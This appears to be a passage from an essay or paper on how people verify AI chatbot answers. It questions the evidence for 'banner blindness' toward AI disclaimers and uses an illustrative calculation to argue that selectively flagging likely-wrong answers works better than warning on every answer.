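The evidence that people learn to ignore AI warnings is weak. Todkar reports "banner blindness" because texts about AI scored 3.11 for influence with a disclaimer at the top and 3.12 without one, but a difference that small shows nothing about attention. Each participant also saw only about ten texts in one sitting, too short a time to study a habit. In the larger banner experiment, the warnings barely reduced the chatbot's influence even when they were new, which suggests a different problem.

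Checking more does not have to take more effort, though the objection also assumes it does. Highlighting evidence on the page and ranking the most useful sentences first both improved accuracy while reducing the time spent or the amount read. Under the earlier model of when a check is worthwhile, readers have a reason to use these tools even when little is at stake, because the tools make checking easier.

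A design that interrupts people will probably last longer if it does so rarely and for a good reason. Suppose 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer carries a warning, 91% of the warnings appear under right answers. Suppose instead that software marks 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It then marks about 100 answers, of which 54 are wrong, so a reader who checks the marked answers finds an error more than half the time. These figures are invented, but the selective highlighting in the car experiment had a similar advantage. The danger is that readers who have learned to rely on the marks may trust unmarked answers more than they did before, including the 36 wrong ones that the software misses.
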